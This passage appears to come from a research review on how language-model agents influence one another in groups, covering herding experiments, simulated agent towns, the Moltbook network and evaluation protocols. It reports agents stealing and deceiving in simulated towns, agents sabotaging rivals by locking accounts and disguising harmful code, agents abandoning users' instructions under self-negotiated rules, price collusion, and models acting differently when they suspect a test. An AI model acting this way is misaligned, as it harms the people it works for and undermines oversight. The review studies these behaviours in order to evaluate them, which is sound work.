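Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages if they see what others have chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* adapted an experiment on music downloads in which people could see how popular each song was. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The next agent saw the updated number of recommendations for every song.

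For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one population without these counts and 16 with them. Eight of those 16 also had the most popular songs at the top of the list. Different samples of agents running on the same model recommended nearly the same songs without the counts, but parallel populations developed different favourites when the counts were included.

For all 13 models, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal when agents saw no counts. A researcher who looked at only one of these populations could easily have mistaken the effect of chance early choices for the model's own preferences.

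The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups could change their minds, but here each agent acted once and the counts never fell. Popularity also affected which lyrics an agent chose to read, and the agent could recommend only songs whose lyrics it had read.

Human popularity rankings moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 populations. Language models' rankings did not consistently do so, and their average change was close to zero when the list was ordered by popularity. The comparison with people is only rough, because people heard the songs and could choose how many to try.

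Models that reason before answering were less prone to herding, as were models with higher scores on a general capability index. But De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely. I think the results differ because the agents had different information. A capable model can judge a song from its lyrics, but when a prompt contains only a list of other agents' opinions, following the majority may be the most reasonable response.

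### Whether the fitted values transfer

A rule is most useful if researchers can fit it in one setting and apply it in another. El and colleagues' rule predicted choices well on questions and in networks that they had not used to fit it. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had more mixed results when they changed the topic from electric cars to a four-day working week. The six models ranked in roughly the same order by how much disagreement remained (rank correlation 0.83), but the best-fitting rule changed for two of them. Doubling the number of agents and rounds also changed the best-fitting rule for some models.

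Because the agent must choose between two options, h may describe a lean that the agent wouldn't otherwise express, as with forced choices on questionnaires. The two options also don't capture cases where the agent softens its view without switching.

Most of the groups were also made up of copies of one model, so their agents had similar leanings. The formula can give a rough estimate for a mixed population. Suppose half the agents run on a model that chooses A 65% of the time alone, and half on one that chooses it 35% of the time, with J = 1.5 for both. An even split is unstable, and chance determines which option the majority chooses. If the majority chooses A, the agents that chose it 35% of the time alone would choose it about 86% of the time.

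El and colleagues tested one mixed population, with 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their rule scored 80–82% when predicting the next round, about the same as for single-model communities, and it worked similarly well for both models' agents.

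## Simulated towns and social networks of AI agents

In most experiments so far, agents exchanged a few messages and had little to do except answer questions. Other researchers have let agents interact for days or weeks, with memories, money and a choice of what to do next. Researchers decide which models take part in a simulated town, but they can only observe a public network for AI agents, which makes it much harder to tell which changes came from peers.

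### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same rules and the same ten roles, such as risk researcher and conflict mediator.

The agents could visit more than 40 places, write blogs, trade credits and vote on new rules. Their energy fell constantly and they died if it reached zero, so they had to spend credits to restore it. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by convincing the others that it had achieved something. Agents could also punch each other, steal credits or set fire to buildings, although these acts were criminal according to their instructions.

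| Town | Recorded crimes | Crimes per day | Alive at the end | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 332, of which 98% in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.3 | 0 (all died within 7 days) | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 46 | 0 (all died in about 4 days) | Few |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 46 | 10 | 55–85% in favour |
| Mixed | 352 | 23 | 3 | About 55% in favour |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. The daily rates count only days when a town had living agents. By that measure, the Grok and Gemini towns were equally violent, and Grok's total is lower because its town ended sooner. The GPT-5-mini agents did little, even to survive, so their total of only two crimes is weak evidence of restraint.

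Akkil and colleagues read the 98% approval rate in the Claude town as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the voting rule may have contributed. A proposal passed automatically once seven of the ten agents, including the proposer, supported it. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 per proposal, so voting seems to have usually stopped once about six agents had backed the proposer. Up to three opponents of a proposal may not have voted before it passed.

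The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, which shows that a model can look best on one measure of conduct and worst on another. Akkil and colleagues had another model flag suspicious statements, then checked the flags against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases of an agent pleading poverty while holding credits in the Claude town, compared with 3 in the Gemini town and 4 in the Grok town. One false plea sent to five agents counted as five cases, so the number of separate incidents was much smaller.

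The prompt told each agent to maintain its "influence" and listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so. It then said that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role description also recommended "physical confrontations". The crime count therefore partly measures how a model resolves conflicting instructions. But every town used the same text, so the large differences between the single-model towns still support the view that a town's behaviour profile depends on its model.

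### The same models in a mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5-mini agents and two Claude agents. For each model, Akkil and colleagues compared the share of actions that broke a rule in the mixed town with the share in the model's own town.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
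| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the other agents around it. Emergence AI goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. It cites the Claude agents' coercion and theft in the mixed town.

The evidence about Claude is very thin, consisting of three acts by one agent, Kade, in a single quarrel. After Flora, a Gemini agent, burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from Flora twice. The other Claude agent in the town, Lovely, broke no rule. Kade committed no violations in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If it broke rules there at the same rate as in the mixed town, it would be expected to commit about 1.3 violations, and would have about a one-in-four chance of committing none.

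Kade's behaviour also looks more like retaliation than like learning a norm, since it targeted only the agent that had wronged it. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so its profile may always have included a small chance of retaliating. The comparison suggests the opposite effect for deception, since Claude agents deceived one another in their own town but committed none of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed town.

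The change in Grok is much larger. The three Grok agents in the mixed town committed 10 violations, but would have committed about 105 at the rate in their own town. Akkil and colleagues argue that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained them. A simpler explanation is that violence in the Grok town led to more violence. One agent punched another, the victim hit back at once, and within 90 minutes a third agent had stolen from the victim. Grok agents surrounded by peers that rarely retaliate would have fewer fights even if their own tendencies stayed the same.

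The roles could also explain part of the change. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues gave each role to only one model, and Grok played the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In the Grok town, Grok also played the resource strategist Flora and the conflict mediator Anchor, who were both in the first day's fights. Akkil and colleagues directly compare only one role, Kade, who broke rules in 3.6% of actions when played by Grok in the Grok town and 0.07% when played by Claude in the mixed town.

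If every model had kept the violation rate from its own town, the mixed town would have had roughly 385 violations. The breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and Grok accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference. Agents running the same model can also behave very differently in the same town. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations, while the third, Anchor, broke rules in only 0.6% of its actions, even though it had the role that recommended confrontation.

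Deaths and scarcity also make the comparison harder. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town could have levelled off because the agents grew more restrained, but according to Emergence AI it levelled off when seven of them died. How poor a town is also depends partly on its agents, who can give credits away or steal them. An agent moved to another population therefore gets a different economy as well as different peers.

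Akkil and colleagues also show only one run of each town. They ran each several times and found the same broad outcomes, but they don't say how much the numbers varied. Some of the published figures disagree. The mixed town has 352 crimes in one account and 237 violations in the other, and Flora's fires number 56 in one passage and 28 in a table. Emergence AI sells agent systems and uses the results to argue for formally verified safety architectures, so it has an interest in concluding that testing models alone isn't enough. It does say it isn't making causal claims about the models.

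The population effect is plausible, especially for Grok, but showing it would require repeated runs in which the models swap roles and the supply of credits stays fixed.

### A few extremists among 104 agents

Flora and Mira committed most of the violations in the mixed town, but they did not lead the other agents to commit arson. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested how a few extreme agents affect a population. They built a network of 104 agents, each connected to about six others, and usually made five of the agents extremists. They instructed the extremists never to change their answers and to recruit others.

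In one scenario, the extremists promoted an outsider candidate and spread claims of election fraud. The ordinary agents rated six statements on a scale from 1 to 7, read what reached them through the network, wrote in a diary and rated the statements again. The table shows how many points the ordinary agents moved towards the extremists' answers, averaged over the six statements.

| Model | After one round | At the end |
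|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

After one round, all four models seemed about equally easy to sway. Claude then moved most of the way back to its original position, mainly in the second round, while the others stayed where they were. An experiment that allowed only one reply, as many Asch-style experiments do, would not have shown this difference.

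In a second scenario, about a financial crisis, the number of extremists made almost no difference. DeepSeek agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten. This is surprising because the number of stubborn agents mattered a great deal in De Marzo and colleagues' work on tipping points. The message may have spread to nearly everyone, however many extremists there were. Or much of the movement may have had little to do with extremists. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, and the later prompts added a description of the agent's surroundings and its own diary. The two explanations are hard to separate without a run that has these additions but no extremists.

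Chen and colleagues did include such a baseline in a game where pairs of neighbours repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. The extremists always defected. Overall cooperation fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. Five extremists with about six neighbours each would take part in roughly 30 of the 312 games per round. Even if nobody had cooperated in those games, GPT-5.5's rate would have fallen by only about 9 points, not 12, so some defection probably spread to games between ordinary agents. After meeting an extremist, several agents wrote in their notes that cooperation in general "feels unsafe", which may be how the defection spread.

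### Separating the model from the persona

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did rotate which model played which persona across runs. They simulated a social network 214 times, with 20 to 40 agents running on two to four different models. Each persona had a name, a short biography and sample posts. The researchers never told the agents which models were involved, whereas the prompts in Emergence World named the agent's own model.

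The researchers counted the comments each agent's posts received, then measured how much of the variation in those counts was explained by the agent's model and how much by its persona.

| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by gpt-oss-20b received the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it, and agents running on every model tended to avoid posts by Magistral-Small. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post when gpt-oss played it and 8.9 when Magistral did.

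The increase with the number of models is probably smaller than it looks. Every four-model network contained both gpt-oss and Magistral, the two extremes, but only one of the ten possible pairs does. The other measure, how far a model's share of comments exceeds its share of agents, also tends to grow as models are added, even if their relative popularity stays the same. If one model's posts always attract twice as many comments as any other model's, it gets 2/3 of the comments in a two-model network, which is 33% above an equal share of 1/2. With four models it gets 2/5, which is 60% above an equal share of 1/4. For gpt-oss, the excess rose from 48% with three models to 93% with four, whereas this effect alone would have raised it to about 57%.

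Roytburg and Ippolito also trained a classifier to tell from a text's wording which model wrote it. It was right 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. A similar classifier identified the persona 33% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among the 43 personas. The agents were therefore playing their personas, but the model's own style was easier to detect. Once the analysis accounted for wording and length, knowing the model barely improved predictions of comments, so the models seem to have attracted attention through what they wrote.

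This is good evidence that models in a mixed population remain distinguishable, at least in style. It doesn't show whether they keep their own opinions, because an agent could adopt all of its peers' opinions and still be easy to recognize from its phrasing.

### A social network for AI agents

The personas in those simulations came from real accounts on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and people are only supposed to watch. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected records of activity by 148,000 agents in Moltbook's first month, including about a million posts and three million comments.

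The researchers tested whether agents wrote about the interests listed in their profiles. A program converted each profile, post and comment into a list of numbers, then used these to score how similar each text was in meaning to a profile. For comparison, the researchers paired texts with the profiles of randomly chosen agents and took the score that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. When texts were paired with the profiles of the agents that wrote them, 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments exceeded that score. Posts therefore matched their agents' profiles barely better than chance.

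The match also weakened over time among agents active for at least a week, with average similarity falling from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. But random pairs had a median similarity of 0.491, so these agents barely matched even on the first day.

The decline was steeper around an agent's most popular post. Among the 9,214 agents with enough data, the average similarity between posts and profile fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their persona. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that social rewards pull agents away from their declared identity. But they didn't compare this drop with the change around an ordinary post, and an agent whose similarity was falling anyway would show the same pattern.

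The content of the posts suggests another reason for a fall in similarity scores. About 57% of posts in the dataset were automated entries for creating and trading a digital token, and these made up 96% of posts on 9 February. If an agent with a profile about philosophy starts producing token entries, its similarity score drops sharply, even though no other agent has persuaded it of anything.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested peer influence more directly in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* and found almost none. They first split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. The two halves usually differed only modestly, and the most active agents changed least. The agents didn't move in a common direction or towards the average content of the network.

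To measure the effect of votes, they divided an agent's posts into successive blocks of ten and calculated whether the next block moved towards the posts that others had liked:

net progress = change in distance from the least-liked posts − change in distance from the best-liked posts

A positive value means the agent wrote more of what had earned votes. The values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes among the posts.

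They tested the effect of reading a peer's post in a similar way. For each comment that an agent made on another's post, they compared that post with the agent's 20 posts before the comment and its 20 posts after. The later posts were no more similar to it than the earlier ones, and the results were much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

These tests could have missed some influence. They measure the subject of a text better than its stance, so they might barely detect an agent switching sides on an issue it kept writing about. The second test also requires at least 40 posts from an agent, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven. It therefore covers only unusually prolific agents, which may be more automated than the rest.

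### How agents can drift without influencing one another

Feng and colleagues report that agents drift from their personas, while Li and colleagues report strong inertia. Feng's team measured how far an agent was from its profile, and Li's team measured how far it was from its own earlier posts. Both teams used the same program to compare texts, so the scoring method doesn't explain the difference in results. An agent can match its profile badly and still be consistent, for example if the profile describes a chess coach but the agent writes about AI memory every day from the start.

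The drift may not have come from peers. The solo runs in the policy experiments showed that agents can leave an assigned position while reading only their own text, and an agent on Moltbook can do the same in public. This would explain why the posts after an agent's greatest success differ from its profile even though the votes have no detectable effect. Li and colleagues' shuffled votes serve a similar purpose to a solo run, because they show how much change to expect if votes had no influence.

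Agents on Moltbook also had few back-and-forth exchanges in which to persuade one another. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 91% of the threads with comments, the author of the post never commented. In 86%, no comment received a reply. Among pairs of agents in which at least one responded to the other, only 3.3% had responses in both directions, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. A classifier found no argumentative connection between 65% of comments and what they answered.

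The inertia of Moltbook's agents is therefore compatible with the high conformity in Asch-style experiments, where the other participants are scripted to disagree with the subject. It may also matter whether an agent remembers what it has read. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, whereas Li and colleagues list memory as one of Moltbook's features. Whether an agent has lasting memory probably depends on how its owner set it up.

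Some evidence suggests that agents influence each other within a single thread. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7% of the comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. The subjects of the hostile posts may also have provoked some of this hostility. In either case, the agent is reacting to one text and may return to its usual manner in the next thread.

### Instruction files and human operators

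Moltbook agents mostly run on OpenClaw, a free program that works continuously on the owner's computer. Once an owner adds Moltbook to it, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries out the steps (every 30 minutes from early February). If the company edits the checklist, thousands of agents may change their behaviour on the same day. An observer who sees only the posts could mistake this for a new social norm spreading from agent to agent.

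Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the instruction files and found six changes during the 40 days they studied. They argue that agents follow the checklist and mostly ignore general encouragement. For example, the routine included commenting but had no explicit step for upvoting, and 97% of comments received no upvotes. The instructions also used the community called "general" in every code example, and 63% of all posts ended up there. The study found that 98% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, but this is less informative about their character because many may have just followed the example.

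The estimates of each change's effect are less convincing, because activity on the network was fluctuating widely at the time. On 14 February the files banned cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community, and such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If that share had stayed the same, the overall drop in posting would still have cut them to about 4,700 a day.

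Another rule, from 8 February, limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly all of these were posts, so agents averaged less than one comment each, far below the limit of 20. The flood of token entries came the next day, so many of the new agents may have joined only to post those.

The agents' owners are harder to observe than the files. Nearly every account with a linked owner belonged to a different person, and 71% of those owners had neither a picture nor a description on their own social media profile. An owner can give an agent private instructions or tell it exactly what to post. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*, cited by Feng and colleagues, attributes many of the network's viral episodes to humans. A sudden change in an agent's views might therefore come from its owner rather than from other agents.

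Some accounts may make very little use of a language model. The busiest account still active at the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for any agent to read a post and write a considered reply. A script that repeats itself would count as an agent with strong inertia, and would make the population look more resistant to peer influence than its real agents are.

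The data also rarely show which model a Moltbook agent runs on. Only 1.5% of the agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of those named Claude. Researchers therefore can't compare an agent with the same model answering alone, as they can in a simulated town.

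## How to evaluate a model's character when peers matter

Evaluators need to know which changes count as failures before they can judge a model's behaviour in a group. The developers' published aims are a reasonable place to start.

### What developers aim for and what they test

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long description of the character it wants them to have. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that this character should stay "fundamentally stable" whether Claude is helping with fiction, discussing philosophy, solving a technical problem or handling an emotional conversation. Claude may adapt its tone, and it can rebuff attempts to change its values through role-play or persistent pressure.

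That passage concerns different tasks and pressure from people. For dealings with other AI systems, the January 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should keep the core values and judgement it would apply to humans in the same roles. If one Claude agent directs others, they should treat its messages as instructions, but it should treat their replies only as information. Claude should be courteous to an agent that represents somebody else, such as the other side in a negotiation, as long as that agent is courteous too, and may become suspicious of it if it shows ill intent. Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance on such settings.

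Anthropic's aim therefore covers core values but not every stance. On hot-button political issues, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude by default to discuss the arguments and keep its own opinion to itself. An experiment on whether Claude's view of abortion softens in a group would measure an opinion that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to express. It would be more relevant to compare how often Claude volunteers a side when it is alone and when every peer has just volunteered one.

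OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. They shouldn't infer such a request from what they think people want to hear, which is roughly what Törnberg and Schimmel found models doing. By extension, a GPT model that takes a side only because five other agents have would also break this default, at least in spirit.

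*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version of the spec with the old one and identifies two additions that matter for groups. GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. This matters because group evaluations nearly always use simulations, and their results could be worthless if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is in one. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's document consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character. An evaluator can check rules one at a time, but assessing character requires judging whether different actions reflect the same character.

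Both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of these aims. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published tests of how well models follow OpenAI's document. Running such tests twice, once normally and once with other agents' replies in the prompt, would be a simple way to find out which rules models still follow when they see other agents' answers.

In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever Claude model it ran on. Groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases when they ran on Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17–36% when they ran on the other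 models.

This gap shows how much a group loses by failing to pool what its members know, which is different from the effect of peer pressure. An agent with only its own share of the facts might well have chosen the worse option without any peers. The totals also don't distinguish agents that kept a decisive fact to themselves from agents that mentioned it and were ignored. An evaluator could separate the two by recording whether each scattered fact came up in the discussion.

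In another experiment, three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Every model Anthropic tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by locking their accounts or disguising harmful code as another agent's work. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, though in some of these one agent had locked the others out first. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. All the agents were Claude models, so the results may not apply to other developers' models or to mixed groups.

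### Splitting a score into its parts

Sometimes neither the model nor its setting alone explains the model's behaviour, although evaluators often want one number for how much comes from each. This invented example shows such a case, using two models' average stances on the same questions.

| | Alone | In a group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
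| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Each score is a sum of five terms:

score = overall average + model effect + setting effect + interaction + noise

Model A's average and the average for working alone are each 0.05 above the overall average of 0.35. If only these two effects mattered, A would score 0.35 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.45 alone. It scores 0.6, and the remaining 0.15 is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of model and setting. The interaction has the same size in all four cells, but it is negative for A in a group and for B alone.

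The interaction is three times as large as either main effect. Because variance depends on squared effects, the interaction accounts for 82% of it (0.0225 of 0.0275), while the model and the setting account for 9% each. The ranking also reverses, so someone who tested both models alone and picked B as the more moderate would get the less moderate one in the group. Averaging over the two models would be no better, because one model's score falls by 0.4 in the group and the other's rises by 0.2, so the average fall of 0.1 describes neither.

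Solo tests can still be useful when there is an interaction. Suppose being in a group halves every model's score, so one model goes from 0.8 to 0.4 and another from 0.4 to 0.2. The same arithmetic gives an interaction of 0.05, but the ranking is unchanged and one simple rule predicts both group scores. A reversal is more serious because no such rule, applied equally to every model, could predict it from the solo scores.

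With a single run per cell, the interaction can't be told apart from noise. If each cell has n independent runs and scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, the standard error of all three effects is:

standard error = s / (2√n)

With s = 0.3, one run per cell gives a standard error of 0.15, as large as the interaction itself. Twenty runs per cell reduce it to 0.034, which is enough to establish the interaction but not the main effects of 0.05. Those reach two standard errors at 36 runs per cell. Agents that have read one another's messages aren't independent, so a whole discussion among 25 agents counts as one run.

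### A test protocol

The split shows that model A scores 0.4 lower in a group, but not why. Each of the following steps rules out one wrong explanation.

1. Ask the model the questions alone many times, in several wordings and with "it depends" as a permitted answer. Without this step, an evaluator can mistake ordinary variation, or the effect of a forced choice, for a change of view.
2. Ask again after some neutral text, with no discussion in between. This keeps the effect of simply being asked twice from being counted as influence.
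3. Give the model a solo run with as many turns as the group discussion, the same instructions and the same amount of its own text in view. This rules out crediting peers with drift that happens anyway, which was most of the movement in Jang and colleagues' debates.
4. Run the discussion with peers mostly in favour, then with peers mostly against. If the model moves the same way both times, it is drifting towards its default or towards agreement with whatever statement is on the table.
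5. Use groups of copies as well as mixed groups, and rotate which model plays which role. A model can look firm among its copies only because none of them challenged it. Rotation prevents an evaluator from attributing a role's behaviour to a model.
6. Restart the agent from the finished transcript and ask for an answer that no peer will see. This separates a change that appears only in front of peers from one that persists without them.
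7. Give the model a task in which its stance should affect what it does, such as drafting the leaflet for shopkeepers or dividing a budget. This catches models that keep saying the right thing while acting differently, and models whose conduct holds although their statements change.

The results of step 4 can be used to separate the peers' influence from drift that occurs whichever side they take. Suppose a model starts at +0.2 and ends at +0.5 with favourable peers and at +0.1 with opposed ones. The peers' influence is 0.2, half the difference between the two endings. The drift is +0.1, the average of the two shifts (+0.3 and −0.1).

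Steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 together break down model A's fall from 0.6 to 0.2. With invented figures for the steps in between, the result could look like this:

| Condition | Model A's stance | What the change from the row above reflects |
|---|---|---|
| First answer alone | 0.60 | |
| Asked again, no discussion | 0.55 | Being asked twice |
| After a solo run | 0.40 | Writing and rereading its own text |
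| After a group discussion, in private | 0.30 | Reading peers |
| After a group discussion, in public | 0.20 | Answering in front of them |

Half of the fall would have happened without any peers, and only a quarter is a change that A maintains when its peers can't see the answer. These figures are averages over many runs and would not add up so neatly in any single conversation.

Making the solo condition equal to the group condition is hard. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in open-source software while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that worked separately. With Mythos Preview, the sharing agents found 266 flaws and the separate ones found 21, but the sharing agents also used about four times as much text (27 million tokens, or word fragments, against 6.5 million). Adjusting for this reduces their advantage from nearly thirteen to one to about three to one.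 Roughly half of the flaws they found were also in parts of the software that the separate agents had no instructions to search. When those flaws are excluded, the two methods did about equally well for the amount of text used. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have mistaken the effects of more text and a wider search for the effects of cooperation.

Step 7 matters because models' general knowledge about influence is a poor guide to what they do. Every model in Anthropic's experiments understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus may be wrong. According to Anthropic, they were not disposed to act on this without a prompt. An evaluator would therefore have learned very little from a questionnaire about whether one should trust a majority.

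### When a change is warranted

Even a perfectly measured shift in a model's views may be a good thing, because a model that keeps its stance on closing the city centre whatever it reads can't learn from a good argument. But if a model adopts the view of each new speaker, it has no view of its own to report, and its final answer depends mostly on who spoke last.

The cause of a shift matters more than its size. Suppose one peer cites figures showing that shops in a car-free street lost a fifth of their customers, and another says only that most people oppose the plan. A model that moves by the same amount after either message is too easily swayed, and one that moves after neither is ignoring evidence. A better model should move noticeably after the figures and very little after the bare claim, and move back if it learns that the figures were invented. The evaluator doesn't need to know the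 right answer to the political question to test this, only which reasons are relevant and which facts are true.

Evaluators can also vary details that shouldn't affect a model's stance, such as the order of the arguments or whether their authors belong to an arbitrarily labelled group like "Group Green". If the stance changes while the arguments stay the same, the change is a fault whichever stance is better. Many models would fail this test, since Soffer and colleagues found large effects of arbitrary colours and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found large effects of speaking order.

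The number of peers is harder to classify, because a majority can be real evidence. Take a factual yes/no question on which each agent, including the one under test, is right 70% of the time. Four peers say yes and the agent itself had said no. If all five judged independently, and neither answer was likelier beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are:

(0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ÷ (0.7 / 0.3) = (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 13 to 1

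The agent would be right to switch if its four peers had judged independently. But if the peers always give the same answer, they supply only one judgement, and the agent is as likely to be right as they are. Copies of a model are much closer to this second case. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming project at the same time, 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name. Agreement among copies deserves far less weight than agreement among independent judges, so a model that yields equally to both makes a mistake even if it often ends up with the right answer.

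Making models generally more sceptical would not solve this. Besides testing groups with scattered facts, Anthropic tested how well a single agent copes with a liar. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent about the lies, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models.

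More scepticism would help an agent against the lying scout, but it would hurt a group that needs to believe the one member who holds the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that no single "dial" for trust can fix both problems. Hussain and Nielbo earlier found much the same trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones. Evaluations should therefore include both kinds of task, because one that rewards only firmness will favour models that ignore a lone dissenter with good information.

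A change of view can also be reasonable for each agent but bad for the group. If three agents defer to a majority that seems well informed, each may improve its own odds of being right, but the group loses anything they knew but didn't mention. An evaluator who looks only at individual accuracy would miss this loss. It would help if agents stated their evidence before seeing anyone's conclusion, then changed their minds as freely as the evidence allows.

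Core values need a different standard from opinions. Anthropic wants Claude to be open to other viewpoints, so Claude can revise its estimate of how a car ban would affect shops without going against Anthropic's aims. But peers should have almost no influence on whether an agent does something like sabotage. An agent that sabotages a colleague's work because a colleague did it first goes against those aims, even if an excellent argument persuaded it.

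In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the rival agents ended their conflict by holding a contest for the fastest version of the program, and the losers accepted the winner's language. This was much better than sabotage, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under rules the agents had negotiated themselves. The agent told to use Rust had also looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other runs, agents stopped and asked for a human to intervene. That is safer, because it leaves the choice between conflicting instructions to the people who gave them.

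### Testing the model or testing the group

Solo tests take far less compute than group tests. Asking 40 questions 20 times each takes 800 replies. Doing the same with groups of five agents over four rounds takes 16,000, and testing two splits of opinion in both same-model and mixed groups raises that to 64,000. Each group reply also takes more compute, because the agent has to process what the others have written.

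Solo scores are also easier to compare. Two laboratories can give different models the same questions and compare the results, whereas a group score depends on the particular combination of models, roles and speaking order. Using a fixed panel of downloadable models as peers would make group scores more comparable, and anyone could rerun the test years later. But the panel would gradually become less like the agents that a new model interacts with in use.

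Testing the deployed group can reveal failures that a solo test misses. In Anthropic's experiment with scattered facts, all the models would have scored the same in a solo test, although their groups differed greatly. Other failures can only happen in a group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

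The group under test should have the same size and task as the group that will be deployed. When Anthropic increased the number of agents building a computer game from 10 to 80, the share of their proposed changes that made it into the shared program fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The task matters as much as the size, as the sepsis and news teams showed. The test should also include any safeguards planned for deployment, such as a safety lead or prompts that preserve disagreement. Even a realistic test is of limited use if it is run only once, and Emergence World has only one published run of each town.

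A less expensive option between the two is to measure how one model responds to many combinations of peer opinions and use those responses to predict what a group would do, as De Marzo et al. and Flint et al. did. The evaluator can then check the prediction against a few real discussions. This works best when peers influence the model only through their stated opinions, so it would probably miss the sepsis failures.

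Solo tests with a set of scripted peers are therefore usually enough for comparing models or tracking a new version. Before a team of agents handles patients' treatment or a company's prices, its operator should test the team on that work, and repeat the test whenever one of the underlying models changes, because replacing a single member can change how the others behave.
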